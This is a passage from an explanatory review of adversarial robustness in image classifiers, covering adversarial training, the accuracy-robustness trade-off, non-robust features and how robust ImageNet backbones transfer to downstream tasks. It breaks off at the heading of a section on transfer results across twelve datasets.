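# When robust, human-like representations help or hurt performance on downstream tasks

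## Reused representations, and three properties people want from them

A deep neural network for images is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. In an image classifier, the last layer outputs a score for every possible label, such as "traffic light" or "mud turtle". The layer just before it outputs the network's *representation* of the image, a vector of activations that other tasks can reuse. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) writes this vector as R(x), where x is an image with d pixel values. R(x) has k entries, and k is usually far smaller than d. Each entry is one learned feature, and the score for a label is a weighted sum of these features.

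Learning good features from scratch takes a lot of data and computing power, so people usually do it once. They *pretrain* a network on a large dataset, then reuse it as a *backbone* that supplies representations for *downstream tasks*, meaning tasks other than the one it was trained on. The classic dataset for pretraining is ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Many newer backbones don't use category labels. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that these models now serve as general-purpose backbones for tasks as different as object tracking and robot perception, and increasingly for clinical decision support and driving.

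### Two ways to reuse a backbone

The two usual methods differ in whether they change the backbone's weights. In *fixed-feature transfer*, the practitioner freezes the backbone, runs the downstream images through it, and trains only a simple classifier on the resulting vectors. The classifier is usually linear, so the method is also called a "linear probe". *Full fine-tuning* starts from the pretrained weights and adjusts all of them by gradient descent on the downstream images. It takes more compute and often gives higher accuracy. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) studied both methods.

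The frozen case shows most directly what a representation contains. A linear classifier can only weight the features and add them up, so if the backbone maps photographs of two aircraft models to the same vectors, no choice of weights will separate them. Under full fine-tuning, the network can learn the missing distinction from the downstream data, so a good score is weaker evidence about what pretraining supplied. However, a low score with a frozen backbone shows only that the information isn't readily available, because the backbone may encode it in a form that a linear classifier can't use.

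In 2020, the accepted view was that backbones with higher accuracy on their original task transfer better. Simon Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also gave better features for other datasets, and that results with frozen and fine-tuned backbones were correlated. Salman and colleagues objected that accuracy on the original task doesn't fully describe a representation. Two networks can label ImageNet equally well using quite different features, and training methods, such as adversarial training, affect which features a network learns.

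### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that make the average loss small, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's scores depart from the correct label. Networks trained this way have a well-known weakness: an attacker can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference, and yet the network's label changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the training objective:

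min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over images x and their labels y, δ is a perturbation added to the image, and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest perturbation allowed. The formula is easier to read from the inside out.

With the weights held fixed, the inner step attacks the network by looking for the δ within the budget that raises the loss the most. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the allowed region, nudges the image in the direction that increases the loss, moves it back to the edge of the region if the nudge went too far, and repeats. They checked the approximation by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images. The losses it reached were tightly bunched, with no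 outliers. This suggests that an attacker who follows gradients will have trouble finding a much worse perturbation, though it doesn't rule out that an isolated one exists.

The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image, using the image's original label. The attack then starts over against the new weights. Training this way is slow. Engstrom and colleagues took seven attack steps per update, so each update needed roughly eight gradient computations instead of one.

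The size of a perturbation depends on the *norm* used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets every value move by about 1.6% of its range. An ℓ2 budget of 3 can move every value by about 0.8%, or turn three black pixels white and leave the rest of the image unchanged. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ limit as a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", but said that the field needed fuller notions of perceptual similarity.

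A network's *clean accuracy* is its accuracy on unmodified images, and its *robust accuracy* is its accuracy on images that an attacker has perturbed within the budget. A weak attack overstates a network's robustness. Some defences defeat PGD by making gradients useless to the attacker, without removing the vulnerability. For that reason, Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, used AutoAttack, by then the standard test, which combines four attacks, including one that needs no gradients.

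The ImageNet figures in the ResNet-50 rows come from Engstrom and colleagues (2019), who used PGD attacks. The figures in the other rows come from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and were measured with AutoAttack. The attack budgets also differ, so the robust accuracies in the upper half of the table can't be compared directly with those in the lower half.

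| Network and training | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 76.1% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | ℓ2, ε = 3 | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-101, adversarial | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| Swin-L, adversarial | ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Adversarial training lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 18 points. The robust Swin-L, a much larger transformer, has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary ResNet-50 of 2019, so a robust backbone no longer has to be a poor classifier in absolute terms.

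### Robust, human-like, understandable

*Robustness*, in the sense used so far, means that small changes to the input, within a stated norm and budget, don't change the output. Robust accuracy measures this property. Robustness alone guarantees very little about a representation. For example, a backbone that returned the same vector for every image would have perfectly stable features but be useless.

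*Perceptual alignment* is agreement between a model's similarity judgments and those of people. A typical test shows people three images, asks which is the odd one out, and checks whether the same image is the odd one out when measured by the distances between the model's vectors. Hoak and colleagues made broader comparisons, testing 118 vision models on 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compared the models' activations with recordings from primate visual cortex, and others compared their responses with human behaviour. Average alignment was only weakly related to robustness. Neural alignment explained at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy, and behavioural alignment explained about 7%, and that only under the weakest attack. The relationship depended a good deal on the kind of likeness measured, and a few individual benchmarks explained much more of the variation, notably those that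 test whether a model classifies by shape or by texture.

*Interpretability* is how well people can tell what a feature represents and when it is active, as measured by a stated test. Colin and colleagues built two such tests. They first used sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as combinations of a few directions out of thousands, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. Each participant then studied one of these features using a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps showing where it fires in each photograph. In the first test, the participant clicked on the spot in a new photograph where the feature should fire. In the second, the participant described the feature in words, and the researchers scored how well the description fitted the image regions that activate the feature and how far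 it agreed with other people's descriptions. They analyzed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. Tests with right and wrong answers matter because people's confidence is a poor guide to their understanding. Of the six models, DINOv2 gave participants the most confidence in their descriptions but came last when they had to point to where its features fire.

A model can have one of these properties without another. Reznik and colleagues found a clear case of robustness without human-like judgment. They paired up four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers in a pair would confidently put in different categories, such as lion and race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. People largely agreed with each other, and the majority choice of the other viewers predicted a person's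 answer 85 to 87% of the time. On the pictures generated for its pairings, each classifier matched people's choices 48.6 to 51.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

The design doesn't force this result. The two classifiers always disagree, so they can't both be right, but one of them could have matched people's choices nearly every time. In a simulation where people's choices followed one model's predictions, that model scored above 85%. Seventeen other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures did better, matching individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, but participants matched one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of the 17 were no closer to people than the rest. The test measures category choices, not similarity judgments, so it bears on perceptual alignment only indirectly. Reznik and colleagues' explanation is general, though.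 Adversarial training constrains a network's output in a small neighbourhood around each natural image, and the objective doesn't specify where the category boundaries should run beyond those neighbourhoods.

A representation can also be perceptually aligned without being interpretable. In the study by Colin and colleagues, models that agreed more with people about broad similarity (whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass) tended to have more interpretable features, with a rank correlation of 0.84 on one dataset. Agreement about fine visual similarity, such as between two butterfly species, showed no such relation. With only six models, the missing correlation is weak evidence that no relation exists. Still, a model might rank butterflies exactly as people do while using a hundred diffuse features that nobody could name. A feature can also be interpretable without being robust.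 One that everyone recognizes as "wheel" on ordinary photographs may still switch on for a picture of grass once an attacker has adjusted the pixels.

### Why researchers treated them as one

The argument for linking the three properties was developed in 2018 and 2019, mostly at MIT. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reasoned that adversarial training builds an *invariance* into a network, meaning a kind of change to the input that doesn't change the output. People are also invariant to tiny pixel changes, so a network trained this way should be closer to human vision. As evidence, they computed how strongly each pixel affects the loss and displayed the result as an image. For ordinary networks the image looked like noise, while for robust ones it followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would pick out.

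Engstrom and colleagues applied the idea to representations. They began with a defect of ordinary networks, which can give similar representations to two images that have nothing in common for a person. If we adjust the pixels of a photograph x₁ by δ to minimize the distance ‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖, where x₂ is an unrelated photograph, the two representations become nearly identical, but the adjusted photograph still looks almost the same as x₁.

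With an adversarially trained network, the same procedure produced a picture that resembled the second photograph. The representation was approximately *invertible*, meaning that one could start from the vector, or even from random noise, and recover an image with the recognizable content of the original. This worked for photographs from categories absent from the training data. Training on small perturbations also changed the network's behaviour well beyond the perturbation budget ε used in training. When Engstrom and colleagues limited how far the pixels could move, the robust network's representation stayed far from its target until the limit was much larger than ε.

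Their other main experiment examined single features. To see what a feature responds to, one can adjust an image until that entry of R(x) is as large as possible. For ordinary networks the result tends to look meaningless. Earlier work had produced better pictures by adding *regularization*, extra terms or steps that favour natural-looking images, but then one can't tell how much of the picture comes from the network and how much from the regularization. Robust networks gave recognizable patterns without it. The same feature yielded the same pattern from different starting images, and the pattern also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most. By stopping the process early, the researchers could add stripes to an otherwise unchanged animal.

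They therefore proposed treating robustness as a *prior*, a preference built into training for some kinds of features over others. Convolutional layers are an older example of a prior, since they build in the assumption that shifting an object across the image shouldn't change what it is. Adversarial training would build in the assumption that changes too small for people to notice shouldn't matter, and so push the network toward features like those people use.

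By 2020, researchers were discussing the three properties together. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) reviewed the benefits of robustness beyond security. They expected robust models to be closer to human vision and "consequently more interpretable", and suggested that human-meaningful features might explain why such models transfer well. They also warned that the claims about human alignment rested mostly on visualizations, and that nobody had yet tested them in proper experiments with people.

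### From invisible changes to useful features

According to this argument, people don't notice certain small perturbations, so a network whose features also don't respond to them has more human-like features, and those features are more useful for other tasks.

The starting point is true more or less by design, since researchers choose ε small enough to make it so. Later experiments partly support the inference to human-like features. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) used much the same inversion procedure as Engstrom and colleagues but asked people to assign each image to one of 16 categories. Images matched to the late layers of ordinary networks were close to unrecognizable. Adversarial training made them clearly easier to recognize, while training on random noise of the same size did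 not. Even the best were still harder to recognize than natural images, and among 25 adversarially trained models, robustness was not significantly correlated with how recognizable the images were (a correlation of 0.31, p = 0.099).

Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of the same small network that seemed equally robust, and people recognized the images from one far better than those from the other. This pair is weaker evidence, because Hoak and colleagues later suspected that earlier figures had overstated the robustness of the family that one of the two belongs to. They had to drop that family because they could not run AutoAttack on it.

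The match is only partial because human-like invariance requires more than robustness does. A robust network gives the same label to inputs that look the same to people. For its invariances to be human-like, inputs that the network represents the same way must also look like the same kind of thing to people. Adversarial training targets only the first requirement, so any improvement on the second is a side effect, though Feather and colleagues' evidence suggests that it does occur.

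Transfer experiments have to test whether human-like representations are useful, because pictures of features can't show this. Salman and colleagues saw reasons to expect either outcome. Robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet, and lower ImageNet accuracy usually meant worse transfer. But if you can recover an image's content from its representation, the representation has kept much more than the label, and a new task might need that extra information.

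They also gave a toy example of how the step can fail. Suppose the images in a downstream task are black except for one pixel, which has brightness δ in one class and zero in the other. If an ordinary backbone preserves this difference, the classes can be separated perfectly, however small δ is. A backbone trained to be invariant to any change of size ε will tend to map both classes to the same place whenever δ is smaller than ε, so a linear classifier on top of it can't tell them apart. Some real tasks also depend on faint detail, and for those the right budget may be very small or zero.

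## Why removing brittle features can cost accuracy

Salman and colleagues' example of the faint pixel is an extreme case, because that one pixel carries the whole label. Most images contain many clues, some strong and some faint. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues described a simple classification task with both kinds of clue, in which a network that gives up the faint ones loses accuracy whatever the training method.

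### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Every example in this task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p (for example, 0.95) and −y otherwise. The other d features are much weaker predictors of y. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a small positive number, and the noise is independent across these features.

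Suppose that d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1/√d = 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. Its sign therefore matches the label 99.87% of the time. This is almost five points better than the strong feature, so training a network for clean accuracy encourages it to use the weak features.

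Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.06, an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, and shifts every weak feature by that amount away from the correct label. Each shift is tiny compared with the noise, but they all point the same way, so the mean of the average moves from 0.03y to −0.03y. The averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attack can move x₁ from 1 to 0.94 but can't change its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is still 95% accurate.

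Adversarial training finds this second classifier. A weight w on a weak feature adds wη on average to a linear classifier's score for the correct label, but the attacker can subtract 2wη. Any such weight lowers the worst-case score, so the best weight is zero. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, under slightly stronger assumptions (η of at least 4/√d, which would be 0.04 here). Ordinary training gave it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gave it exactly p for both.

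Something similar happened with real data. A linear classifier trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens used even pixels that were only faintly correlated with the label. After adversarial training, it used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold that depended on the perturbation budget. Deep networks lost accuracy when trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy was 92.2% with ordinary training, but fell with adversarial training to 89.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 86.5% at 4/255 and 79.6% at 8/255.

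### Why no classifier can have both

Perhaps a cleverer classifier could combine the features so as to be both accurate and robust. The main theorem of Tsipras and colleagues rules this out for their task. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

pδ / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 2η or more. With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ. A classifier that is right on 96% of clean examples can reach at most 76% under attack, and one that is right on 99% can reach at most 19%.

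The attack makes the weak features look exactly as they would if the example belonged to the other class. An example is "contested" if x₁ points to one class and the weak features come from the distribution of the other. About 500 of 10,000 clean examples are contested, and x₁ is wrong in all of them, while about 9,500 of 10,000 attacked examples are contested, and x₁ is right in all of them. The classifier can't tell clean contested examples from attacked ones because both follow the same distribution.

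A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes on the 10,000 clean examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least 400 of the 500 contested cases, or 80% of them. Under attack, it still follows them at least 80% of the time, but they now point to the wrong class. It therefore gets at most 1,900 of the 9,500 contested cases right, which is the theorem's limit of 19% of all 10,000 examples. In the other 500 attacked examples, all the evidence points to the wrong class. A classifier could get some of these right by contradicting the evidence, but it would then make many more mistakes on clean examples, so this doesn't raise the limit.

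More training data doesn't help, because the theorem applies to every classifier, including one designed with full knowledge of the distribution. The classifier that makes the best use of all the features has about 99.95% clean accuracy and, by the same calculation as before, about 0.6% under the attack. With more data, an ordinary learner gets closer to this classifier, so it becomes more accurate but no less vulnerable. In the 5% of cases where x₁ is wrong, only the weak features indicate the correct label, and the attacker can change them.

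The result assumes that the robust features lack some of the information about the label (p < 1) and that the budget is large enough to reverse the features that do contain it. If x₁ always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone and lose no accuracy.

### The same deletion on a new task

The model has only one task, but it's easy to extend to transfer. This extension is an illustration, with numbers calculated from the model's assumptions, not measured on real networks. Suppose a robust backbone passes on only x₁, and an ordinary backbone passes on all 10,001 features. We freeze both and train a simple linear classifier on each for a new task, setting each feature's weight to the average product of the feature and the label over the training examples.

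In one possible new task, the weak features predict the label, each with a mean of 0.03 times the new label, and x₁ is unrelated to it. In another, x₁ still agrees with the label 95% of the time, but the weak features have become pure noise, as might happen if the new photographs came from a different camera.

| Labelled examples | Weak features decide: robust backbone | Weak features decide: ordinary backbone | Weak features are noise: robust backbone | Weak features are noise: ordinary backbone |
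|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 81% | 95% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.8% | 95% | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

The robust backbone is the same in both tasks. When the weak features determine the label, it scores 50% no matter how many examples we collect, because it discards those features. When the weak features are noise, it is much more accurate than the ordinary backbone with few examples, because the classifier on the ordinary backbone can fit 10,000 useless features. This advantage shrinks as we add labeled examples and that classifier learns to ignore the noise. If we kept the old averaging classifier instead of training a new one, the ordinary backbone would stay at 50%.

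Removing brittle features can permanently reduce accuracy when the backbone is frozen, though full fine-tuning could recover some of the loss. Removing them helps most when labels are scarce or the classifier isn't retrained. Most real tasks fall between these extremes, and robust ImageNet backbones have done better than standard ones on some downstream datasets and worse on others.

The model also doesn't specify what the strong feature is. Adversarial training keeps x₁ because an attacker can't reverse it within the budget, and a large patch of green background could be as hard to reverse as the animal standing on it.

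### Networks trained on non-robust features alone

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many brittle features of real images are patterns that also hold for new images, not accidents of the training set. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label y, so that the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is *robust* if this average stays positive after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation for each image, and *non-robust* if it is useful but not robust. In the model above, x₁ is robust because its average falls only from 0.90 to 0.84 under attack, while each weak feature is non-robust because its average falls from 0.03 to −0.03.

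To test whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They started with an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they picked a class at random, used PGD to alter the image so that the network's prediction shifted toward that class, and labelled the altered image with that class. Each change had an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5, so an image labelled "truck" might still look like a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

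The new network got 63.3% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. If the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned nothing about real trucks from them.

A perturbation toward "truck" might add a slight trace of a robust truck feature. In a response to the paper, Gabriel Goh found that this kind of leakage could account for a small amount of the test accuracy. A harder version of the experiment addresses this problem. Instead of choosing new labels at random, Ilyas and colleagues relabeled every image as the next class in the list, so all the dogs became "frogs". Visible dog features then predicted "frog" throughout the training set, and a network that relied on them would misclassify the test photographs of dogs. The network still classified 43.7% of all the test photographs correctly.

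The researchers repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet categories into nine animal groups. Accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted ones, compared with 96.6% for normal training. The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because CIFAR-10's classes are the same size, while dogs make up 118 of the 203 categories in Restricted ImageNet.

Another experiment did the opposite, filtering non-robust features out of the data. The researchers rebuilt each CIFAR-10 image from an adversarially trained network's representation of it, using much the same inversion procedure as Engstrom and colleagues. They started each reconstruction from an unrelated image, so the result contains what the robust network responds to, and anything left over from the starting image is unrelated to the label. As a control, they did the same with an ordinary network's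 representation. They then trained new networks on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way.

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

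Changing only the images made an ordinarily trained network fairly robust, and longer attacks didn't lower its robust accuracy of 48.2%. This is good evidence that much of the vulnerability comes from features in the data. The drop in clean accuracy is harder to interpret because the control images lost almost eight points without any filtering for robustness, so most of the ten-point drop could come from the rebuilding process.

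The experiments don't show that every adversarial perturbation works through useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but can't be used to train a new one to classify normal images, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that such cases exist. A limit that matters more for transfer is that the test photographs came from the same dataset as the training photographs. Non-robust features learned on CIFAR-10 therefore carry over to new CIFAR-10 images, but they might be anything from fine fur texture to traces of image resizing. Fur texture could be valuable for another task, while resizing traces would be like the noise in the illustration above.

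Adversarial training also doesn't have to delete a feature completely. Ilyas and colleagues analyzed the case of two classes that follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance. The ordinary classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance s, so it relies heavily on directions where the signal is small but very consistent. For small enough ℓ2 budgets, adversarial training leaves the means alone but replaces s with

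s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ gets smaller as the budget grows. Take 1/λ = 0.1. A direction with variance 1 is then treated as if its variance were 1.19, and keeps 84% of its weight. A direction with variance 0.01 is treated as if it were 0.137, and keeps only 7%. The training method turns down faint, precise signals much more than broad ones, and a larger budget turns them down further.

### Are real classes that close together?

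The strongest reply to the theorem is that real images don't satisfy its assumptions. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets, including MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (house numbers cut from street photographs). For each training and test image, they found the nearest training image from a different class, using the ℓ∞ distance.

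| Dataset | Typical budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates and very noisy images. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, or about 54 steps out of 255. Under the usual limit, an attacker can change each pixel value by up to eight steps, so the two images would stay far apart even if both were moved toward each other.

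Yang and colleagues then proved that a gap of this kind is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two possible images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each image to the class with the closest member. A clean image is at distance zero from its own class and at least 2r from every other. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks smaller than r.

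This proof doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap. The weak features follow normal distributions, which are unbounded, so any combination of their values could come from either class. Yang and colleagues say that image classes don't overlap in this way, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't intrinsic to image classification.

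However, their measurements can't show that the theorem's condition holds, because they cover only the images in a dataset and the theorem requires a gap between classes across all the images that could occur. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and the Tsipras model shows how large it can be. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the model with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. Two examples from different classes differ in 10,000 noisy features, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of those differences. Even the closest such pair would typically be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attack budget of 0.06. The sample would look even better separated than CIFAR-10, but no accurate and robust classifier exists for this distribution.

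A better argument that a classifier can be both robust and accurate is that people seem to be both. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, point out that researchers choose perturbations that people can't see, so a person who labels the images correctly will also label the attacked versions correctly. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, noting that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore. They also argued that, even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, current networks may still get their accuracy from non-robust features, and would then lose accuracy when adversarial training removes them. This weaker claim is the one that matters to someone choosing between two existing backbones.

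Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that current adversarial training methods fall short in generalizing to new images. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of the training images when they were clean and about 93% when they were under attack. On test images, it classified 83.5% and 43.5% correctly. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On SVHN, with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still reached a clean accuracy of 96.7%, more than two points higher.

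*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reached a similar conclusion using networks with a built-in limit on how fast their output can change as the input changes, which lets researchers guarantee a minimum robust accuracy. It identified learning robust classifiers that generalize as the main difficulty and stressed the importance of the amount of training data.

### How correct extra examples can do harm

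Adversarial training can hurt clean accuracy, which is puzzling if a robust and accurate classifier exists. The perturbed images have correct labels, so they should work like additional training data. Raghunathan and colleagues used a small regression problem to show how correct additional data can make predictions worse.

The target equals θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃, with true weights θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. We have one training example, (0, 0, 1), which determines θ₃ but not the other two weights. Like many learning methods, ours picks the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets θ₁ and θ₂ to zero, which happens to be correct for θ₂ but is wrong for θ₁.

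Now we add the example (1, 1, 0) with its correct target of 1. This example requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the method gives the smallest weights that satisfy this, 0.5 and 0.5. This halves the error in θ₁ but adds an error of 0.5 in θ₂. Whether the model improves depends on the inputs it is later used on. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. The new example increases the error whenever the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁.

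The true rule in this problem is both perfectly accurate and robust, and the method would find it with enough varied examples. Accuracy falls because there are few examples, and the preference for small weights leads to a poor choice among the rules that fit them. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore accept that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, but reject the claim that the loss must persist with unlimited data. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the number of labelled images grew.

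This seems to contradict Tsipras and colleagues, who found that adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but reduced it as the training set grew. Both observations may be parts of one curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues (2020) in which the gap first widens and then closes as data increases, if the perturbations are too small to change the true label. With larger perturbations, the gap remains even with infinite data.

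If a lack of data is part of the problem, unlabelled images might help, since they are easier to collect. Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, which first trains an ordinary network on the labelled images and uses it to guess labels for the unlabelled ones. It then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. They proved that this removes the trade-off completely for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

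| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust consistency training | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The additional images raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by almost 13, so the two can improve together. But the ordinary network also improves with the same images, and the robust network's clean accuracy is still 4.6 points lower, compared with a gap of 7.9 points without the unlabelled data. Finite data therefore explains a good part of the loss in this experiment. The rest could come from still having too little data or from useful features that really are non-robust.

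The guessed labels also matter. Robust consistency training uses the unlabelled images only to train the network to keep its output the same under attack, and it gave lower clean accuracy than plain adversarial training. In robust self-training, the robust network learns from the ordinary network's guesses, which brings its predictions back toward those of the ordinary network.

Whether worst-case training lowers accuracy also depends on what the network has to ignore. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%. Turning a photograph a little doesn't remove any fine detail that a classifier needs, and the photographs it classifies later may well be tilted.

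### The cost on current benchmarks

Years of work on better training have reduced the loss in accuracy without removing it. The clean accuracy that a robust model loses compared with an ordinary model is easy to confuse with the difference between the robust model's own clean and robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, records the figures needed to calculate the difference between clean and robust accuracy. To measure the loss relative to ordinary models, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary ones.

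The last column of the table below gives the average clean accuracy lost relative to an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture. The averages cover the 41 CIFAR-10 models, 10 CIFAR-100 models (a version with 100 classes) and 30 ImageNet models for which Bunzel found such a match.

| Benchmark and ℓ∞ budget | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Difference | Average clean accuracy lost |
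|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 20.0 points | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% | 32.6 points | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 16.7 points | 8.5 points |

These were the latest catalogued figures in July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better models may exist. The robust accuracy for ImageNet may also be slightly too high, because the model uses an add-on called MeanSparse. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RobustBench lists stronger attacks that lowered the scores of MeanSparse models by two to three points, which moved one of them from first place to second on CIFAR-10.

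The averages include many old models, and the best recent ones lose less clean accuracy. RobustBench lists an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 with 94.8% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Raghunathan and colleagues got 87.3% from the same architecture with plain adversarial training. A 2023 version trained with 20 million synthetic images has 92.4% clean accuracy and 67.3% robust accuracy. The loss in clean accuracy has therefore fallen from 7.5 points to 2.4, while robustness has increased. We would expect this if much of the original loss came from too little data.

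On ImageNet, the ten most robust models average 77.9% clean accuracy, which is 4.6 points below the median ordinary model trained without additional data and 13 points below the best. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks. Some of those networks were trained with older recipes, so the true accuracy loss for a given architecture could be larger than the one in the table.

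CIFAR-100 has the largest loss, as both explanations predict. It has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so a shortage of data should hurt more. It also requires finer distinctions, such as between a maple and an oak, which may depend on the kind of faint detail that adversarial training suppresses.

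## Robust pretraining: where it helps and where stronger robustness hurts

Adversarial training lowers a backbone's accuracy on ImageNet, but for someone who wants to use the backbone to tell aircraft apart, this matters only if it also loses the features they need for aircraft. In 2020, two groups tested this directly by comparing networks pretrained with and without adversarial training on new datasets. Both found that robust backbones transfer better, but their detailed results show that this depends a great deal on the dataset and on ε.

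### The best of each kind on twelve datasets

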